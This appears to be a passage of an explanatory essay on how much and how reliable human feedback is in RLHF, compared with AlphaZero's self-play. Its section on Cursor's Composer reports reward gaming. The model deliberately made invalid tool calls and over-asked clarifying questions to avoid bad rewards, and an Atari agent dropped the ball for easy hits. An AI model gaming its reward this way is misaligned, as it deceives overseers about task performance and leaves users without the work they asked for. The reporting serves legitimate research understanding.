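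### Does RLHF need 44 million labels?

AlphaZero needed so many games partly because it began by playing at random, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the data for RLHF at tens of millions of tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining, or very roughly one token for every 100,000.

A small number of labels can therefore improve a model a lot. In the summarization project, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback over the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether spending a similar number of hours on additional high-quality demonstrations would have worked better than collecting comparisons, because they considered it too expensive.

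A preference label and a game result can carry similar amounts of information. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and a win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits. AlphaZero also learned from its search's move probabilities, which took computing time but no human effort. Counting only game results therefore understates how much feedback AlphaZero received, although the search relied on a value network that had learned from those results.

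The two systems differ more clearly in the time they need for additional feedback than in their totals. Another million chess games would take about 12 minutes on the same machines, while another million labels, at three minutes each, would take people 50,000 hours.

Those extra labels may also improve the reward model only slightly. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, their reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued beyond their full dataset, the next 1.1 points would take another 3,240 hours of labeling, and the 1.1 after that would take 6,480. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points without any new labels.

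Scoring a finished chess game costs no more for superhuman programs than for beginners, because the test for checkmate is the same. But labeling a model's answers tends to get harder as the model improves. Almost anyone can reject a garbled answer, but choosing between two plausible proofs may take a mathematician half an hour. At an assumed $100 an hour, that label costs $50, or 50 times as much as the label in the summarization example.

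Published evidence on this rise in cost is mostly indirect. Lambert reports that buyers must book labelers for mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead, which suggests that qualified people are scarce. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI systems produce more complex responses. They suggest that an AI system could help, for example by explaining why one response is better so that a person can check the explanation. A language model can also replace the labeler at a much lower price, though its judgements have their own problems.

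Labels of every kind don't necessarily become more expensive as models improve. A reader can often say which of two emails sounds friendlier, however capable the model that wrote them. Since RLHF now mainly shapes style, some of its labels may stay cheap. The increase in cost matters most when judging well requires finding a subtle error.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are expensive, researchers can try to learn more from each one. A labeler's choice between two responses provides a full bit of information only when either choice is equally likely beforehand. If the reward model correctly predicts that 99 percent of people would choose response A, asking a labeler provides 0.08 bits on average.

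When the reward model predicts 50 percent for a pair of responses, people may really be evenly split, in which case another label teaches the model very little. But the model may instead have seen too few similar comparisons to know which response people prefer. Labels help much more in the second case, so a good selection method has to distinguish between the two and can't rely on the 50 percent prediction alone.

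Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. Training brings their predictions closer together for pairs like those already labeled, but the predictions remain scattered for unfamiliar pairs. If four networks all give response A a 50 percent chance against B, the variance of their predictions is zero, so the pair is a poor choice for labeling. If they give 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent, the average is still 50 percent but the variance is 0.10, and a label would show which networks are closer to the truth.

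For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the labeler receives the pair with the highest variance. In one example from the paper, the policy has to classify the sentiment of a remark about water in vegetables as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a labeler's choice between them would show almost nothing about which answer people consider correct. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

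The method saves labels by using more computation, since the policy has to generate 16 responses for each comparison. The extra networks add well under 5 percent to the reward model's parameters.

The full algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Earlier versions of such frequent updating tended to work for a while and then collapse. In the basic update, the policy makes a response more or less likely in proportion to

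p − ½

where p is the predicted chance that the response beats the other one in its pair. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive number to this quantity prevented the collapse without slowing down learning.

### How large are the measured savings?

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Both started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's responses, so some of the tenfold reduction in labels came from collecting them on the current policy's responses instead. A version that updated just as often but picked its pairs at random also beat ordinary RLHF, and choosing the pairs by variance improved the results much further.

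The labels in this experiment came from a reward model rather than from people. Google had trained the reward model on real human feedback, and it was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. This simulator drew each choice at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so its labels were noisy. But the noise followed exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumed, and human inconsistency may not. The same simulator judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited its errors would have scored higher for doing so.

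The percentage of labels saved might also differ from the percentage of hours saved. Labelers could judge high-variance pairs quickly, because the responses differ in substance, or slowly, because they have to work out which response is right. An experiment with a simulator cannot show which is the case.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match a billion ordinary labels with one million, a thousandfold saving. They fitted the win rate of each method, as a function of the number of labels n, with the curve

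w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the policy draws level with the starting policy, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The billion-label point lies 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 prompts available for training.

The projected saving is sensitive to b. For the saving to grow from the tenfold measured at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times that of ordinary RLHF. If it were 1.9 times, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold. The projection also depends on both curves keeping their shape far outside the data.

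Earlier work reported smaller savings, which Asghari and colleagues put at two- to fivefold on a much narrower range of prompts. They also cite a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, which found that selecting comparisons by uncertainty significantly improved reward models but left the language model itself unchanged. Even with a tenfold saving, matching AlphaZero's number of judgements would take 220,000 hours, or about 110 working years, down from 2.2 million hours.

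### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

Labelers can only choose among responses that the policy writes. If the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in 10,000 and each comparison uses two random responses, that answer will appear in about one of every 5,000 comparisons. If its probability rises to one in 100, it will appear in about one of every 50.

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that makes unfamiliar responses more likely, so that labelers get to judge them. It relies on optimism, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as acting as though conditions were better than current estimates suggest, within the limits of statistical uncertainty. The policy should therefore try an unfamiliar response that might be excellent, and the label then either supports the optimistic estimate or lowers it.

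A bonus can fail to have this effect. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined a common design that fits the reward model by minimizing

L(r) − κB(r)

Here L is the usual loss on preference labels, B is the bonus and κ sets the bonus's strength. In this design, B is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve under the scores r, after subtracting the KL penalty. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus does not change the resulting policies under the usual KL penalty.

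Reward-model scores have no fixed zero, so the fitting procedure can increase B by raising every score equally, without making unfamiliar responses any more attractive. Earlier methods used approximations that departed from this design, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of them worked in practice.

Their own bonus discourages the policy from repeating what the starting policy often writes, which leaves more probability for rare responses. They apply it only to responses that lost a comparison, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. After three rounds of training, the bonus raised the win rate over the original model from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0% for a Mistral model, and from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0% for a Llama model. A reward model supplied the preferences. The experiment measured how much quality improved, not how many labels the bonus saved.

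The gain was larger on problems where the starting policy seldom found a good answer. Li and colleagues took about 12,000 mathematics problems that a Qwen model had failed to solve in two attempts. An automatic checker decided which of its answers were correct. Without the bonus, the trained model solved an average of 56.9 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts across three separate test sets. With the bonus, it solved 61.9 to 62.8 percent, depending on the version.

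Exploration can reduce the number of labels needed and still be expensive to run. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) points out that exploration requires frequent human feedback and real-time updates to a large model, and proposes using existing comparisons to reduce the number of new ones needed. With updates after every 64 labels, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, collecting 20,000 labels would take more than 300 rounds of human judgement. The simulator could answer each round immediately, but human labelers would need about three hours of combined work.

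## How soon can human judgement correct a policy?

People can judge a response only after the policy has written it, and the policy may change before their labels reach the reward model. Suppose labelers spend Monday marking down answers with too many headings. By Thursday the policy has dropped the headings but started inventing references, which none of Monday's labels cover.

Corrections reach AlphaZero much faster. In Silver and colleagues' chess training run, 1,000 steps took about 46 seconds, during which the program finished about 63,000 games. If a newer network replaces the old one every 1,000 steps, as in the run that McGrath and colleagues examined, a bad habit can lead to lost games within a minute or two.

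### Labels in weekly batches

Early RLHF projects collected labels much more slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their older data, fitted a new reward model and trained a new policy against it. They collected 22,000 comparisons this way, in addition to 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier models.

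To test whether newer labels helped in themselves, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's data came entirely from the project's first model. The other's came in equal parts from that model, a version that picked the best of several responses, and the weekly RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Meta also collected labels weekly for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). The first of 14 batches held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356. The researchers trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each new round, they gathered comparisons from the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it was trained on.

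A full run of reinforcement learning on the policy could start and finish between two weekly batches of labels. One iteration of PPO on the largest model took about 330 seconds, and a run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours. At 512 responses per iteration, the policy generated about 100,000 to 200,000 responses in that time.

### How quickly labels go out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Meta project, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses as its labels age. The researchers trained 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. They kept collecting comparisons and tested each new reward model on earlier and later batches. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the annotator;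 guessing would score 50 percent.

| Newest labels in training | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on a batch dated 25 days later. It did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, so most of the loss came within the first month. Training on each new batch restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches. On a harder set of comparisons, which annotators made while chatting with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent to 50.3 percent, which is no better than guessing.

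The policy's own changes probably explain only part of this drop. The product gained new features during these months, such as image generation, and the mix of users and conversations may have shifted. A reward model for a live product has to keep up with all these changes, whereas the rules of chess stay the same throughout AlphaZero's training.

Training on prompts from older conversations can also limit how much a policy improves. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. They then randomly assigned users to one policy or the other in an A/B test. Engagement depth, which measures how much people used the product if they used it at all, was 10.6 percent higher for the policy trained on newer prompts.

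*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. The reward model also reads the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes text. After every policy update, the reward model trains on pairs of responses it has just scored, with the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. This raised the win rate on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with ordinary training.

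The method helps the reward model adapt to new kinds of response from the policy, but it cannot show what people think of them. If the reward model ranks an invented reference above an honest admission of ignorance, the new pair will contain the same mistake, and only a new human judgement could reverse the order.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has come closest to matching AlphaZero's pace with human feedback. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. That is about 4,600 a second, more than three times the rate at which AlphaZero finished chess games, although many requests produce no suggestion and so receive no feedback.

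Jain illustrates the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the policy's expected reward only when the suggestion has more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the suggestion's size.

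The reward comes from what the programmer did, so no reward model has to predict the programmer's judgement. The policy update raises the probability of each sampled suggestion in proportion to its reward. This update correctly estimates how to improve the policy only if the current policy produced the samples.

Samples from an earlier policy can push an update in the wrong direction. Suppose that programmers accept suggestion A 45 percent of the time and suggestion B 75 percent of the time, so their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.5. An earlier policy showed A 90 times and B 10 times, so A earned a total reward of 18 and B earned 5. The current policy shows each half the time. If it learns from the old samples without correction, the update favors A only because the earlier policy showed A more often. A hundred new samples would give A a total of about 10 and B about 25, so the update would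 favor B. Reweighting can correct the old samples, but it becomes unreliable when the policy has changed a lot, as Ackermann and colleagues showed for preference labels.

Cursor therefore releases new versions of the Tab model to users throughout the day. In September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step, and in that time the model handled 25 to 33 million requests.

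The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new one would make 79, and users would accept about 25 of them. Accepted suggestions hardly change in number, while rejected ones fall from 75 to about 54, so on these figures the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

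### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs automatic tests before releasing it.

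In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are stronger evidence that the method increases what it rewards than that the code got better.

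The post also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, which a model uses to read files or run commands. The team had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Suppose an attempt at a hard task scores +1 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.6. A discarded example effectively scores 0, so an invalid call looks better than an attempt. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scored −1, the attempt would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

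In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not earn a bad reward. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking too many. The team noticed a steep fall in the share of responses that contained edits, and changed the reward to stabilize that share.

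In both cases the policy found an action that the reward treated as neutral. The Tab reward also gives zero for showing nothing, but its designers wanted fewer suggestions, so a drop counted as progress. For Composer, a drop in edits counted as a fault. People had to make both judgements from outside the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users strengthens the incentive for such tricks but also makes them more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users want their work done, so each trick in effect produces a bug report. This argument is plausible for a model that stops editing code, but less so when the trick pleases the user or when the faulty code runs for weeks before anyone notices.

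### From considered judgement to observed behavior

The labelers on OpenAI's summarization project took about three minutes per comparison, whereas a programmer may accept a Tab suggestion after a glance. Cursor's speed depends on such quick reactions, which cost the company almost nothing because people give them while doing their own work. But the company sees only what the programmer did and has to infer approval from it. Someone may accept a line intending to fix it, or reject a correct one because they had another design in mind. An edit may remain in the code because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again.

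Nie and colleagues had access to similar signals but relied on them much less. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send an emoji reaction or leave written feedback. The signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering, and the team used only two, continued conversation and thumbs up, to help select training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators, and the researchers regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

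A written reply gives more detail than a click. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original response with how the model would have responded had it already seen the user's next message, and trains it towards the second response. If a user replies that an answer was too formal, the model can learn a more casual style without a labeler. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also proposes updating the model without annotators, by sending experience from deployment back to the developer.

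The evidence that users' replies make good training data is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback in two large collections of real conversations. Training on what users complained about, as well as on whether they were satisfied, improved results on short test questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Quick reactions may therefore suit small edits and tone better than difficult questions.

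### Waiting for consequences

Two delays separate a response from the feedback on it. One is the time it takes to collect a judgement and use it in training. The other is the time it takes for the response to have consequences that anyone could judge.

Engineering can shorten the first delay, even when labelers work carefully. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy after every 64 comparisons. If 40 labelers worked in parallel and took three minutes per comparison, they would finish each batch of 64 in about six minutes, and 20,000 comparisons in about 31 hours. The weekly schedules of 2022 and 2023 were slow mainly because of how the companies organized the work.

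Hiring more labelers does not shorten the second delay, the wait to see how an answer turns out. A database design may work well until the company's data has grown tenfold, and a patient may need months to find out whether advice about exercise helped. Labelers can read the design or the advice the day the policy writes it, but at that point they can only predict the result.

When a policy is updated faster, more versions separate a design from such late feedback on it. If the design fails after three months, a policy with a new checkpoint every five hours has gone through about 430 versions since it proposed the design, compared with 13 under weekly updates. The extra versions do no harm in themselves, and the lesson may still apply if the current policy makes the same mistake. A developer can get more feedback by following thousands of projects at once, with results arriving every day,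 but each result would still be about a design proposed three months earlier.

Longer tasks will lengthen the wait for feedback even at Cursor. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They also expect the feedback to become clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Developers may therefore have to choose between getting feedback early on part of the work and waiting for feedback on all of it.

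Games also delay feedback, since AlphaZero's first move gets no result until the game ends, perhaps a hundred moves later. But a computer can play the moves as fast as the program chooses them, so a whole game takes only a few seconds of chip time. The program can also average the results of thousands of games from the same opening, whereas a company builds its database once, and if the project fails, the design may not have been the cause.

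A simulator could shorten the wait outside games only where it reproduces the consequences accurately. Jackson and colleagues consider programming unusually favorable for simulation, because developers can recreate the computer that will run the code. They find the user much harder to simulate, and note that models of users introduce their own errors. A policy trained against a simulated user could exploit those errors as it exploits the errors of a reward model.

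Early signs can sometimes substitute for a late result. Nie and colleagues tested new versions on live users for seven days, which exposed a failure their reward model had not detected. The reward model scored version 12's responses above its predecessor's on 70.7 percent of prompts from user conversations, an unusually high figure, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. The version also used far too many emojis, which the team corrected in later releases. A week was long enough to reveal this drop in engagement, but a user who slowly tired of the product over two months would still have counted as engaged.

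Developers could also train a model to predict, from a user's first reactions, whether advice will have helped after six months, much as AlphaZero's value network predicts the result of an unfinished game. But they would have to wait six months for the first results that could correct the model's predictions, and by then the policy might be giving different advice.

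## Does collecting more labels remove their noise?

Game results are noisy too. If White wins 60 percent of the games that pass through a position and Black wins the rest, four results in ten are misleading about who stands better. Averaging over more games reduces this noise. White's measured win rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 games and by about half a point after 10,000. It converges on the position's value for the current players, which may differ from its value under perfect play because an attack that usually wins may have a defense that neither side has found.

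A large enough average cancels out random errors, which fall in either direction independently of each other, but not systematic errors, which push the same way every time. The undiscovered defense acts as a systematic error in self-play because both sides use the same network and overlook the same move. Later games correct this error once the search finds the defense, but nothing in an ordinary RLHF run corrects a mistake that labelers share.

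### When a majority makes things worse

Suppose that several labelers compare the same two responses, that each picks the better one 70 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of five is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

A majority of 15 is right about 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose the worse response contains an error that most people miss, so each labeler picks the better one only 40 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the majority picks the better response 32 percent of the time with five labelers and 21 percent with 15, so adding labelers makes the wrong verdict more likely.

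Collecting more labels can raise a dataset's overall accuracy while lowering it on the pairs where labelers are usually wrong. Suppose labelers are right 70 percent of the time on nine tenths of the pairs and 40 percent of the time on the rest. Using the majority of 15 labels instead of a single label raises accuracy across all pairs from 67 to 88 percent, but lowers it on the biased tenth from 40 to 21 percent. Reinforcement learning then tends to find the kind of responses that labelers wrongly prefer, because they score higher than they should.

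*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: people have a preference about each response, labeling captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. According to the paper, these assumptions hold to some extent, but researchers don't yet have tools to tell how well they hold for a particular label.

Many pairs get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose this so that they could cover more pairs. The reward model then averages across labels, because it has to fit many similar comparisons at once. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer response A to response B, but labelers answer a fifth of all questions at random. A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74 percent of such comparisons, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still ranks first.

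The overlooked error, however, leads 60 percent of labelers to choose the worse response, so the reward model learns to score it 0.41 points higher. A million more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

Bai and colleagues saw signs that training averages out individual mistakes. On about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices.

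### What agreement rates can show

Few prompts come with an answer key, so researchers usually check labels by measuring how often people agree. If two labelers are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 58 percent whether p is 0.7 or 0.3, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

The rates below come from three projects described earlier and two others. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model on separate labels for helpfulness and safety. *TaP* (2025) introduced a method for generating preference data automatically and compared it with human judgement on 300 pairs of responses.

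| Source | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with researchers, on the same type of summary | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labelers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labelers who gave no training data, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
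| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers with each other, on overall preference | 61.7% |
| *TaP* | annotators with each other | nearly 80% |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the labelers. Even within one project, agreement depends heavily on which pairs are compared. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 80 percent of the time when they compared a model's summary with a human one, but only about 65 percent when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. Correcting the current policy requires labels on these harder pairs.

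Some of the disagreement is random error that a vote can remove. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one labeler's choice with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. Independent mistakes would produce almost exactly this gain. By the formula above, people who agree 72 percent of the time are each right about 83 percent of the time, assuming they are right more often than wrong. A majority of three such labelers would be right 92 percent of the time and would agree with a researcher of the same accuracy 78 percent of the time. If the disagreement had come only from pairs on which people split evenly, voting would not have helped.

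However, when labelers and researchers make the same mistake, this test counts it as agreement. OpenAI may have made such mistakes more common by keeping only labelers who agreed with its researchers often enough during training.

A similar limit applies to a test by Ouyang and colleagues, who split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of the labelers they were trained on and 69.6 percent of the choices of the group left out. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the labelers, but it could include biases the labelers shared.

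Labels taken from the same ranking can also share a mistake. A labeler who misreads one of nine responses may misjudge all eight pairs that include it. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings as if they were separate labels, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

Very high agreement between annotators sometimes comes from discarding ratings that disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia collected from specialists and other annotators. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three to five people rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three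 ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points.

Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 0.2, close to a tie. The researchers keep only the three closest ratings, 1, 2 and 2, so the published label is 2, a clear preference for the second response. They credit part of their high kappa to this filtering.

### Wrong labels in Atari games

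Ibarz and colleagues could measure labeling mistakes directly because Atari games have a score. Their human labelers made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers made their simulated labeler give wrong answers at different rates. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent did little harm in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

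Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so the two clips in most short pairs score the same, and only a few labels carry useful information. Suppose 340 of 6,800 pairs differ in score, and a labeler mistakenly states a preference in 10 percent of the others. That produces 646 false preferences, nearly twice the number of real ones. False preferences can therefore outnumber real ones even when the average error rate is low.

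The training method already allowed for some mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that the labeler had answered at random. It replaced the reward model's predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the labeler makes a choice that the model gave a probability of 0.1 percent, the loss is 3.0 instead of 6.9, so one mistake distorts the scores less.

That adjustment does not correct for a labeler who consistently rewards the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which led to a passive policy. More labels from the same people would have given a more precise estimate of these same goals. Yet extra human labels did significantly improve play in Pong, so a biased labeler can still provide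 useful corrections.

### Biases that labelers share

Length, formatting and a confident tone are likely sources of shared bias when labelers judge text. A labeler notices them at a glance, while checking a claim may take several minutes. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers. The crowdworkers still often preferred responses with broken web links, even though opening a link takes only seconds.

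Their reward model also favored confident answers in a test on pairs of responses written by people. It chose the right response in 86 percent of the pairs, but was confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One prompt asked how American presidential elections work, and the preferred answer gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The crowdworkers' taste may not fully explain these errors, because the reward model had been trained only on text written by language models, and people wrote these answers.

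Averaging people's ratings does not supply knowledge that they all lack. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. Individual ratings agreed poorly with the average of the other workers' ratings, with an agreement coefficient of 0.32. OpenAI's o3 agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they examined cases where it differed from the human ratings, and they suggested that the workers may have lacked expertise or time. The researchers are not neutral judges, since they designed the test, but hurried raters could well have all missed the same points.

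Instructions and training can also give a group shared habits. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments, which a labeler can do without knowing whether the program works. In the data from one supplier, Scale AI, most ratings were clear preferences near −2 or 2, while ratings from another supplier, Translated, clustered near zero. The researchers suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements, though easier prompts in Translated's data could also explain the difference.

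Suspected biases are hard to remove. A long answer may win because labelers are lazy or because it covers more of the question. In the *Rent-Seeking Language Models* experiments, a penalty on length made the trained policy worse. To choose the right penalty, developers need to know how much of the preference for longer answers is deserved, and the labels don't contain that information.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in judgements of an agent's behavior over time. People may give too much weight to their first impression, or to the most intense moment and the ending, but they may also have good reasons to care about the order of events. The researchers built reward models with a memory, which learned such effects from simulated labels. Even if a model can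 predict the effect of a strong ending, we can't tell from its predictions whether that effect is a mistake.

### Training that expects wrong labels

Noise-robust training tries to limit the influence of labels that look wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate number δ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison:

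P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)))

A positive δ can account for a label that contradicts the scores. Training charges a penalty of λ times the size of each δ, which keeps most of them at zero. For given scores, the best choice is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0)

If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so δ is positive only when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. If the gap is three points, δ is 3, and the predicted probability of the label rises from 5 to 50 percent. This reduces the size of the label's gradient on the score difference from 0.95 to 0.5.

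The method assumes that corrupted labels are sparse. In a simplified setting, Bukharin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the error in the learned rewards. One part shrinks as the number of labels n grows. The other is proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, so it disappears only if s grows more slowly than n. If 100 of 10,000 labels are corrupted and 1,000 of a million, s/n falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. But if a shared bias reverses the answer on a tenth of all pairs, it corrupts 1,000 labels in the smaller dataset and 100,000 in the larger, so s/n stays at 10 percent.

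Shared bias also undermines the method's outlier detection, which gives less weight to labels that conflict with the rest. If most labelers prefer long answers, the reward model learns to score them higher. The method would then reduce the influence of the few people who read closely and chose a short, correct answer.

One of the paper's own experiments seems to contradict this. The researchers trained simulated robots on labels from a shortsighted labeler, who gave more weight to the most recent steps in every clip. The robust method still helped, even though this error is systematic. With the strongest version of the bias, a running robot called HalfCheetah earned 79 percent of the return it would have earned with the true reward, compared with 69 percent under ordinary training. The biased labels probably looked inconsistent because the reward model scored each step separately and had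 no simple way to represent a preference for recent steps. A language model can easily represent length or tone, so labels biased toward those would look consistent.

The same experiments show that the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they harm training. When the researchers reversed the labels on the clearest pairs, about 6 percent of the data, the HalfCheetah agent still earned 94 percent of the true-reward return under ordinary training. With a quarter of the labels reversed in this way, it earned 9 percent under ordinary training and 21 percent with the robust method.

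Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to real labels, using direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, the win rate over the starting model rose from 59.9 to 64.1 percent for dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent for summaries. The method treated 1.2 percent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 percent of the summary labels as outliers. These shares depend on λ, so they are not error rates. The dialogue labels came from a project by Bai and colleagues in which researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on more than a third of the comparisons they checked.

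### Which errors are curable?

Developers can average out random errors by paying for more labels. On OpenAI's easiest summary comparisons, where researchers agreed 80 percent of the time, the agreement formula implies that the majority of three labels would be right at least 95 percent of the time. On the hardest pairs, where they agreed 65 percent of the time, it would take seven labels to reach that accuracy. At three minutes per label, each pair would take 21 minutes instead of nine. Careless labels are usually still worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and that excluding the labelers with the poorest agreement did not help.

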